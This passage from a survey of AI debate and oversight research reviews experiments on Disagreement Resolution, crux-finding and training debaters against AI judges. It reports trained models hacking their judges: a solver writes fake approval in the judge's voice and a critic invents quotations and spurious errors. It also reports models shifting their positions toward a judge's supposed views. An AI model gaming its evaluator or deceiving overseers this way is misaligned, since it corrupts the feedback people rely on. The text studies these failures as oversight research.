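Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and debater pair, and in 8 of those the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Debate won the other two, both with GPT-4o and Claude as debaters, by 68.3% to 64.7% on SuperGPQA with GPT-4o-mini as judge and by 44.3% to 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam with Gemma as judge. Neither of these two differences was large enough to rule out chance.

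However, beating debate isn't very impressive here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge could have been right half the time by tossing a coin, and debate did no better. Double consultancy beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations, so these judges usually did better when the models didn't answer each other. Disagreement Resolution's lead shrinks from 12.9 points over debate to 5.1 over double consultancy. That smaller lead comes entirely from GLM and Kimi, since double consultancy did better on average with GPT-4o and Claude.

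Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, and ranked the judges on each test by how well they did without help. On average, Disagreement Resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points behind with the two stronger ones. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from a conflict that would confuse a weak judge.

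### How little the judge does

Both pairs of consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The accuracy of Disagreement Resolution therefore depends almost entirely on how accurate the consultants' consensus is. A stronger judge can improve on this only by overruling the consensus more often, which may be another reason the advantage disappeared.

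A judge that accepts nearly every consensus provides little oversight. The judge would have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and always choosing the better consultant, which was right 64.6% of the time. A developer could find out which consultant is better by testing both on questions with known answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude was right in 63.6% of its disagreements with GPT-4o, but the judges were right only about 38% of the time after the two models had talked.

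Jiang and colleagues also ran the comparison on a smaller set of questions, chosen so that each consultant started out right about half the time and always trusting one model would score about 50%. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, and the reported figures average 58.8% for Disagreement Resolution and 42.4% for debate. This is the best evidence that the discussions themselves helped. But the benefit was uneven. GLM and Kimi averaged 63.5%, while GPT-4o and Claude averaged 54.1% overall and only about 35% on Humanity's Last Exam.

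### Naming the crux or changing sides

A consultant that responds to good arguments should give up wrong answers more often than right ones. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed right and wrong answers, and these rates follow from their figures:

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
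| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o changed its answer nearly every time, whether the answer was right or wrong. Claude was only slightly more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. GLM and especially Kimi did better, which fits that pair's better results.

We can estimate how much these differences matter by supposing that each model switched at its own average rate, regardless of which answer was right. The models would still agree eventually, because at some point one would switch while the other didn't. They would usually settle on the answer of the less flexible model, which was also the more accurate one in both pairs. On this rough calculation, the consensus would be right about 54% of the time for either pair. The actual averages were 56.5% for GPT-4o and Claude and 67.6% for GLM and Kimi. Switching alone could therefore account for most of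 GPT-4o and Claude's accuracy, while GLM and Kimi seem to have gained something from the content of the discussion.

This still doesn't show whether listing the conflicts helped. The experiment compares debaters who can't switch and don't list conflicts with consultants who can switch and who list conflicts. It has no condition in which debaters keep fixed answers but mark their points of disagreement for the judge, and none in which consultants may switch without listing conflicts. The goal also changes from winning to finding the right answer. Any of these differences could explain the gain.

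In a further test, the researchers told one consultant at a time either to seek agreement and flatter the other, or to resist agreement unless the evidence supported it. On 126 GPQA questions, the number of right answers stayed between 84 and 86. The wording of the instructions apparently had little effect on why these models switched sides.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* comes closest to the missing comparison. It separates three reasons for changing an answer by having GPT-4o agents reconsider a question alone, after seeing other agents' answers, or after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. An agent that would have changed its answer anyway doesn't count as having conformed. When at least one other agent was right, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones. The agents didn't have to identify a crux, but a test of Disagreement Resolution could use the same design to measure how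 often GPT-4o changes its answer when merely asked to think again.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

In more than a third of cases in the Disagreement Resolution experiment, the consultants agreed on the wrong answer even though one of them had started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. It happened about 60% of the time for GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam.

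The consultants' stated confidence gave little warning that an answer was wrong. They rated it as high, medium or low, which the researchers counted as 75%, 50% and 25%. The models' Brier scores were around 0.1 when they settled on the right answer and 0.5 when they settled on the wrong one. A model that always reported high confidence would get similar scores, 0.06 and 0.56, so the pattern mostly shows that the models were confident whatever they answered. The researchers instead interpret it as good calibration for moves towards the truth and poor calibration for moves away from it.

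Jiang and colleagues prove that Disagreement Resolution beats debate for weak enough judges if the consultants are well calibrated. The proof guarantees that both consultants end up with the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time, where β is the worse of their two Brier scores. Of the four models, Kimi had the best overall score, at about 0.24, but even that makes 1 − 8β negative, so the proof guarantees nothing for any of them.

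Other experiments with groups of models that discuss a question have found the same problem:

- In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. By the third round, they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them, or 23.9%.
- In *The Cost of Consensus*, at least one Ministral agent found the right answer to 53.0% of a set of hard arithmetic problems, but the groups got only 20.7% right.
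- *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) looked at groups of three that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous. They usually settled on the answer that two of them already had, and this was also the most common source of unanimous wrong answers.

Two consultants can't form a majority, so whether they reach a false consensus depends on which one gives way. But a rule that stops the discussion at the first agreement has the same weakness with or without a majority, because it stops at a false consensus just as it does at a true one.

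An agent may also give in without abandoning the premise behind its first answer. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents completed a statement alone, then met other agents who all gave a different answer. The researchers examined the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) of the agents that gave in. Even when they hid or removed an agent's earlier answer, they found its original premise still represented in all four models they tested. This is a reason not to treat every stated agreement as a shared premise, though it doesn't prove that the agents still believed the original one. Whether agents gave in also depended heavily on what they could see. Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer from it raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%.

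All of this concerns models that are trying to help. Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants follow their instructions, and say that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable if a model is dishonest, which seems too generous to Disagreement Resolution. A dishonest consultant could keep its answer and wait for the other to give way, and GPT-4o gave up right answers 86% of the time. In a debate, the honest side could still object when the judge decides. The researchers also prompted the models without training them. A developer who rewarded consultants for the judge's approval might teach them to agree quickly, since the judge accepted almost every agreement.

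### Can models predict their own cruxes?

Double crux works best when people know which of their beliefs would change their minds if they turned out to be false. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, published in October 2026, tests whether language models can identify their own. It has models forecast the same event many times and defines a crux as a question on which the forecasts differ and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. If every forecast of an airline's bankruptcy makes the same assumption about its cash, then cash isn't a crux, even if it seems important.

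Most of the data came from 59 games in the American college basketball tournament. For each team, a model wrote three scouting reports from different points of view. Each forecast used one report per team, which gave nine forecasts per game. The researchers also used 15 events from Metaculus, with 29 or 30 forecasts per event and separate web searches for each forecast.

They collected cruxes in three ways:

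- *In advance.* A model predicted where the forecasts would disagree. For the basketball games, it had read all the scouting reports. For Metaculus, it saw only the question.
- *From one forecast.* A model read a single forecast and listed the premises it depended on.
- *From many forecasts.* A model compared the forecasts two at a time and listed the factual questions on which they took different sides.

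The researchers used the cruxes from many forecasts as the standard. The table shows how much each of the other two lists overlapped with that standard, alongside the overlap expected by chance, estimated by shuffling.

| Source of the cruxes | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: chance | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
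| Taken from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes matched the actual disagreements less often than chance. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that the forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive. One thing they actually disagreed about was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Reading one forecast worked much better, but in basketball this method still covered only 28.6% of the standard list, while a random selection covered 37.8%.

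Vague wording explains only part of the gap between overlap and chance. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap in basketball fell from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the chance level fell while the overlap stayed at about 17%. Three other models also did worse than chance, and models were at best slightly better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model.

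These results have important limits. The main basketball tests used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. Some disagreements may have arisen only because one scouting report mentioned a fact that another left out. The researchers also counted every crux equally, without checking whether changing its answer would change the forecast. Two forecasts could pick the same winner and still produce cruxes, so missing some cruxes may be harmless.

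The study is more discouraging for a debate that asks each side to name its crux at the start than for Disagreement Resolution, where consultants list conflicts after reading each other's reasoning. Listing conflicts at that stage is closer to comparing two finished forecasts. Comparing many forecasts is also fairly cheap, at an estimated 6 to 8 cents for the 36 comparisons per basketball game, not counting the forecasts themselves.

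To find out whether a crux matters, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure how much its answer reduces uncertainty about the main question. If p is the probability that the main answer is yes, the value of a crux is

H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here q is the probability that the answer to the crux is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the main answer after a yes and after a no. H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when its probability is 50%. If a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm made a profit, learning which year the contract belongs to is worth 1 bit, while learning whether costs were 96 or 97 million is worth nothing.

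Dai and colleagues applied this idea to 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model proposed one crux that should have an answer within a 30-day window. They estimated the average value of the cruxes from how far the market price moved when the answers came out. Cruxes too vague to have a clear answer scored zero.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* reports that the strongest model averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random. At a starting probability of 50%, these scores correspond to shifts of about 7 and 5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 did slightly better than random timing, and the researchers couldn't distinguish weaker models from it. Scores rose closely with general capability, so newer models may do better. Cruxes from the higher-scoring models also improved other forecasters'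 predictions on average. A debate designer could use the same measure to score proposed cruxes, replacing the market price with the judge's probability.

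## Training debaters and what it does to their arguments

Most of the debaters described so far were only prompted to debate, but the 2018 proposal was a way to train models. Training could lead debaters towards a single point of disagreement or away from one, depending on what the judge rewards.

### The training loop

Training repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Sample a question.
2. Assign each debater an answer, or let one debater choose.
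3. Run the debate.
4. Show it to the judge and turn the verdict into a reward.
5. Update both debaters so that statements with above-average rewards become more likely.

A verdict covers a whole debate, so the developer needs a way to find out which statement led to it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study by Google DeepMind researchers, picks one turn at random and keeps everything before it fixed. The model writes several versions of that turn, and the debate continues from each version to its own ending and verdict. Only the varied turn affects the update.

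Suppose the loop is choosing among three versions of the loss side's first reply in the profit debate. One falsely claims that the costs were 101 million, another brings up the bank's credit limit, and the third accepts all the figures and disputes only the year of the contract. The loop reinforces whichever version the judge favors, whether or not it shares premises with the other side. If the judge favors the third, the model will more often accept shared premises and go straight to the point in dispute, but if the judge believes the false costs, the model will learn to lie about them.

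Four choices in the loop affect the structure of the arguments:

| Choice | Options | Effect on structure |
|---|---|---|
| Who debates | copies of one model, or different models | copies start with the same knowledge; different models may each know something the other doesn't |
| Who picks the answers | the experimenter or the debaters | assigned answers are always opposed; debaters who choose freely may agree and have nothing to debate |
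| When they speak | at the same time or in turn | speaking at the same time produces parallel openings; taking turns lets the second speaker reply directly |
| What they see | nothing, public statements, or private reasoning too | a debater who sees nothing can't accept or dispute the other's sub-claims |

Taking turns can give the second speaker an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate each other with and without taking turns, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The second speaker can answer everything the first speaker says, then make a final statement that goes unanswered. In training, a model could learn to save its weakest claims for that final statement.

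The studies below measured accuracy, win rates or the quality of arguments. None appears to have counted shared premises or located the points where debaters diverged, so most of their evidence about the structure of disagreement comes from individual transcripts.

### Self-play on short stories

Arnesen and colleagues reported the first clear success in training debaters. An attempt in 2023 had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. Both projects used QuALITY questions with two possible answers and assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time.

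In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a co-author of the study explains that the team fine-tuned a Llama model to debate and trained the judge to be calibrated, because the AI judge in an earlier study had accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could support their claims with certified quotations from it. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge got better at picking the right answer. Debate was the only protocol in the study where this improvement was significant.

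This study's main result is about judge accuracy. Judges can reach better verdicts without a structured disagreement, and the parallel cases about the travelling family came from this same study.

The speaker also pointed out that a more accurate judge is only part of the goal, because developers want to train models that give more accurate answers. It's unclear how a choice between two wrong answers should train a model to give the right one.

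### Training against a judge that can be fooled

The Google DeepMind team measured the accuracy of the answers directly. It trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. One copy, Alice, writes a solution, and another, Bob, writes a critique. Each can reason before writing, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that the team never updated, reads the exchange eight times and votes each time on whether Alice's final answer is right.

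Alone, the judge solved about 67% of the new problems that the team kept for testing. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The team compared debate with two other ways of training Alice:

| How Alice earns her reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge reads her solution | 72.6% |
| The judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| A program checks her final answer against the answer key | 77.3% |

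Training with a judge alone is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Debate closed about 45% of the gap between this baseline and the answer key, which was used only for comparison because debate is meant for questions that don't have one.

A gain of 2 points is small. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but says this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also pools three baseline runs with four debate runs that used different word limits or prompts, and only one run used the answer key.

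The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and may train too long. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy leveled off near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth as before.

Alice's accuracy fell in the baseline because she learned judge hacking, which means winning verdicts in ways unrelated to being right. She wrote comments in the voices of the judge and Bob that approved her own work. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%.

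In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. Alice had to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that the secretary had typed letter 8 by lunchtime. She assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch and got 128. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or might receive it later in the afternoon, and the right answer is 704. Alice filled the rest of her solution with imaginary approval, such as "Bob can't find flaws," and the judge accepted the solution. During training, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

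The researchers don't fully understand why debate prevented this. They suggest that judge hacking is so easy to learn because a trick that fools the judge on one problem will probably work on all of them, while mathematical skill depends more on the problem. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the baseline's judge hacking set in faster.

Two failed alternatives are also relevant to structure. In one, the judge read two complete solutions and chose the better one. Alice learned to hack this judge faster than the baseline judge. This setup is a little like judging parallel cases, although the two solutions could reach the same answer and neither was written in reply to the other. In the other alternative, Alice had to write short numbered steps, which seems to make a solution easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. Explicit steps may need an opponent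 to look for a false step, but the team didn't test numbered steps in a debate.

The opponent also had to keep learning. In preliminary experiments, neither debate with a fixed critic nor debate that allowed draws did better than the baseline.

### What Bob learned to say

One of Bob's critiques comes close to the kind of disagreement this method is meant to produce. Alice had to minimize an expression in three positive numbers. She found a lower limit for their possible values and assumed they could reach it. Bob disputed only this assumption, and the answer depended on it. He said that at that limit, the cubic equation whose roots should be the three numbers has only one real root. The judge worked through the equation, agreed, and ruled against Alice.

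In another debate, Alice had to find when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and she gave two answers. She separately checked the case where the first term is zero and correctly found that it adds no solution. Bob called her handling of that case the "single, outcome-changing error". But the case would add no solution even if her explanation had been inconsistent, so Bob had presented a point of divergence as a crux when it could not change the answer. The judge checked the algebra and sided with Alice.

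Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He learned the same behavior whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against Alice. He looked for steps Alice had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real. Bob's concessions were about whole solutions, so their decline doesn't show how often he would accept a single sub-claim. Still, the decline fits the earlier prediction that a debater rewarded only for winning will stop conceding.

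The rules don't fully reward Bob for finding a false step either, because the verdict depends only on Alice's final answer. If her reasoning contains a mistake but her answer is right, Bob should lose. After finding a mistake, he and the judge may still have to solve the whole problem to know whether her answer is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this is much harder than checking one step and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. The recursive protocols described earlier avoid this problem with an agreed aggregation rule that connects each sub-claim to the answer.

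### When the critic hacks the judge

Adding an opponent can replace one kind of judge hacking with another. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team fixed this by penalizing Bob for going over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but a short limit may also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the 150-word limit, he used more bold text and emphatic language.

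*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a study by Wells and colleagues (2026) that found a similar problem. They trained a Qwen3-30B-A3B model on an easier set of mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. The model could already solve most of the problems, and the Google DeepMind team thinks Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) to leave room for improvement. The team considers its own harder problems more realistic. The reported results cover only accuracy and judge hacking, so they can't show whether the solver and the critic shared any premises.

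Solutions can improve even while the verdicts get worse. If the critic persuades the judge to reject 95% of wrong solutions and 85% of right ones, most verdicts on right solutions are mistaken. But the judge still accepts right solutions three times as often as wrong ones (15% versus 5%), so training still rewards the solver for being right.

Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to keep. In its post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind team explains that it discards everything except Alice's first answer after training. Bob is free to lie as long as his attacks improve that answer. This is reasonable if the developer only wants Alice's answer, but someone using the debate to decide whether to trust Alice would have to read arguments from a critic trained to object to everything.

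The team also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Bob then bluffed openly, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice write a rebuttal after Bob's critique kept the judge's verdicts more accurate, and her solutions became nearly as accurate as they had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. Alice's rebuttals also used capital letters and accusations, so the extra turn helped even though neither side argued as the researchers had hoped. A program that checked quotations, as in the debates about short stories, could have caught some of Bob's inventions.

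In another test, the team gave Bob a fixed set of Alice's solutions and trained him with the answer key. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for him to learn from. This suggests that a critic can identify a wrong answer and still fail to explain the error in a way the judge accepts.

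The researchers also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. At first she did, and once wrote in her solution that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. When they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he invented errors throughout training, but Alice's accuracy still improved. They call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently from one only instructed to.

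### Do two copies know enough to debate?

Alice and Bob were the same model in two roles. Young (2026) argues in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* that this arrangement removes the advantage of debate. The paper is purely theoretical.

Young represents every possible output as a point in a high-dimensional space. Each model can use only some directions in that space, and these make up its subspace. A unit vector w points towards the outputs the judge should prefer. The best score model A can reach alone, K_A, is the length of w's projection onto A's subspace. In a debate, the models can together use every direction that either has.

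The angles between the two subspaces measure how much the models' knowledge differs. If all the angles are zero, the subspaces are the same, and if all are 90 degrees, they have nothing in common. But model B is useful only if its extra directions are relevant to the question. Young calls the length of w's shadow on those extra directions the private information value, η. If A is the better model, then by Pythagoras' theorem the best joint score is √(K_A² + η²), so the advantage of debate is

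√(K_A² + η²) − K_A

Suppose A can score 0.71 alone:

| Private information value η | Best joint score | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The last row matches an example in the paper, where each model has one relevant direction that the other lacks. One debater might have learned the accounting rules for revenue and the other the rules for delivery, on a question that depends equally on both. When η is small, the advantage grows with its square, so tripling η from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the advantage almost nine times as large. Two copies of the same model have an η of zero, so debate adds nothing to what one could do alone.

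Irving and colleagues saw copies as an advantage because two debaters with the same weights are equally capable. Copies also make it harder for one debater to exploit the other's ignorance. If Alice knows the accounting rules and Bob doesn't, she can misstate a rule without his noticing. This is why Irving wanted similar models on both sides of a prover-estimator debate. The private knowledge that makes a debate more informative in Young's model can also help a debater hide a lie.

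The two views disagree partly because they make different assumptions about the judge. Young's judge scores every output perfectly, so it doesn't need an opponent to expose false claims. Young acknowledges that real judges make mistakes, but says this doesn't matter when the debaters share all their knowledge, because debate and single-model training then lead to the same result. The Google DeepMind experiment is evidence against that, because its debaters shared all their weights and training with a critic still gave better results than training with the judge alone. Alice and Bob may have had the same mathematical knowledge, but Bob had an incentive to look for Alice's mistakes, and the judge needed help to detect them.

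Young's result is more useful as a warning about what copies can't add. If neither copy has the information that the customer withdrew its acceptance in a later letter, no amount of training will bring the letter into the debate. Young also cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that oversight improves when the models are different. Models trained for different specialties, such as medicine and law, would be a natural test.

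Young also examines whether debaters with different knowledge will combine it. Suppose each debater gets 10 points if both contribute what they know, 6 if neither does, and 2 if only one does. A debater who holds back to argue for their own side also gets a bonus. The debater who moves first does best by contributing if the bonus is below 4 points, and by holding back if it is higher. The second debater then does the same. Rewarding victory too much can therefore keep useful knowledge out of the debate, even when both sides would benefit from sharing it.

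### Arguing for what the model believes

A model assigned an answer often has to argue for something it doesn't believe. Carro and colleagues tested how this affects debaters, using moral dilemmas and questions with no agreed answer. They asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions five times each and treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145.

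In the main comparison, the debaters wrote at the same time, took three turns each, and argued both sides of every question. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. The researchers measured this with Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from wins and losses, as in chess. They see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

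Another possible explanation is that the judge tended to share the debaters' views, so a debater defending its own belief was often defending what the judge already thought. The judge saw each question 24 times in these debates and chose the same side in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were debating. The researchers suspect that its own beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. The models also seem to have shared some views. For example, all of them put obeying the law above keeping a promise. The study had no right answers to check against, so it couldn't measure whether debate made the judge more accurate.

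Debaters allowed to choose their positions may not choose what they believe. In one part of the study, the researchers told a model that the judge held views opposed to its own, then asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's supposed side, but they rarely abandoned their own when told nothing about the judge's views. A debater that learned during training what the judge likes to hear could do the same, and two copies of it might then both choose the answer they expect the judge to favor.

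However, when GPT-5-chat compared each model's arguments for and against its own belief on the same question, it rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant for all four models. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they aren't sure that this applies to AI systems.

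Models arguing against their beliefs also attacked and engaged with their opponents more. Structured disagreement requires engagement, but a debater can attack everything an opponent says without accepting any of the opponent's premises. A developer who rewarded well-written or combative arguments might therefore favor models that argue against their beliefs.

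## Judging a debate that turns on one point

Training teaches debaters to write whatever wins verdicts, so how a judge decides affects how they argue. When both sides have narrowed their dispute to one claim, the judge can still read the whole transcript and pick the more convincing answer. Alternatively, the judge can decide only the disputed claim, and the aggregation rule then determines the answer from that decision.

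### A verdict on the transcript or a ruling on the claim

| | Verdict on the whole transcript | Ruling on the disputed claim |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reads | every turn, including the bank's credit limit | the exchange about the customer's sign-off |
| The judge decides | whether the firm made a profit | whether the customer signed off the work by December |
| How the answer follows | from the judge's overall impression | yes: 95 + 5 − 97 = 3, a profit; no: 95 − 97 = −2, a loss |
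| Main risk | good presentation sways the judge | the claim doesn't settle the question |

A judge who goes by an overall impression may give weight to the credit limit, since banks tend to lend more to healthy firms. The credit limit isn't part of the sum, but it makes the profit side's case longer and more reassuring. Telling the judge to resist this may not work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a judge working without a critic was prompted to ignore persuasive language, but the model in training still learned to hack the judge.

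A ruling on one point leaves less room for presentation to sway the judge, but the judge can rule correctly on that point and still get the main question wrong. Suppose the debate ends on whether costs were 96 or 97 million, and the judge correctly picks 97, the figure given by the side arguing that the firm made a loss. If winning the last point wins the debate, that side wins, even though the firm still made a profit if the contract belongs to this year. Applying the aggregation rule prevents this mistake because it shows that the ruling on costs doesn't settle whether the firm made a profit.

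The judge can run this test before ruling by working out which answer follows from each possible ruling. If both rulings lead to the same answer, or neither leads to one, the debaters need to find a different claim.

This test can't detect a false shared premise or a bad aggregation rule. If a judge rules correctly on 90% of disputed claims, and the premises and the rule are sound in 80% of debates, only 72% of verdicts rest on both a correct ruling and a sound argument. A judge who assessed whole transcripts and was right 75% of the time might do better.

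None of the studies below compares the two methods on the same debates. In most of those that test whether debate makes judges more accurate, the judge gives one verdict on the whole exchange.

### Early experiments with hidden text

In the first successful experiments, the debaters could read something that the judge couldn't. For the 2023 paper *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, researchers hired about half of New York University's debate team. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy on the kind of short-story questions Arnesen and colleagues later used. They made many of their mistakes by ending the debate too early, sometimes just after they had changed their minds.

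*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found a similar advantage in 2024 with language models as debaters. Human judges did better than AI judges under every protocol. Across debate and consultancy, the human judges still chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 judgments, or 17%. Most mistakes in debates happened because the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

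These results are hard to interpret because the judge couldn't read the passage. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read it too, so part of the gain probably came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge. Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on tasks without hidden text, such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate was little better on these tasks than letting the judge answer alone.

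Their analysis of 24 failed debates shows both risks from the table. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use it. Finding the point of divergence doesn't help much if the judge rules wrongly on it. The other 12 were questions about common misconceptions. In two of these, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

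### A critic for code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026) tests debate on tasks where the judge sees everything. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic from the same model reads it and decides whether to agree, so neither debater has to defend an answer it has assessed as wrong. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right.

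The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out the rule behind some colored grids and applies it to a new one. A program could check every answer. In the main baseline, open consultancy, the proposer argues for its own solution with no critic.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for wrong solutions with one for right solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The F1 score for wrong solutions combines the fraction of the judge's rejections that are correct with the fraction of wrong solutions it rejects. The score for right solutions does the same for approvals.

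The table shows how much the critic changed this score. For a sample of the coding pairs' transcripts, it also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 | Own checks without critic | Own checks with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
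| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The three large gains are statistically significant, but the two small changes could be due to chance. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. This matters in training because approving a wrong solution rewards a model for bad reasoning.

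Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better at recognizing wrong solutions than the judge is alone, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of merely reporting it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from the experiment which one matters more. They also caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

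A good objection gives the judge a point to check, such as an input that makes the program fail or a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. The judge could check it without solving the whole problem. This is close to a structured disagreement because the objection leaves the rest of the solution unchallenged.

The later speeches added nothing measurable. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This suggests that a developer who wants one reliable label per answer can stop the debate after the critic's opening. It isn't evidence against recursive debate, because these debaters had no rule for dividing a disputed claim further.

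Judges in the successful pairs also ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. On these tasks, a developer could have used the critic's opinion directly and done about as well. The judge would matter more if the critic could gain by lying, as it can in a zero-sum debate.

### People and models judging little-known facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests whether debate can change a judge's mistaken beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including mirror life and supersonic aircraft.

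Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence both before and after the debate. The study collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain. In another group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Debate therefore moved people toward the truth, but from a low starting point. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right afterwards. By a rough calculation, 53 out of 92 isn't far enough above half to rule out guessing, and the 9-point lead over consultancy could also be chance in groups of this size.

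Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments combined, 61.3% of judges were right. Among those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of the judgments met that threshold. A developer could train on the confident verdicts and discard the rest, but would then need more debates.

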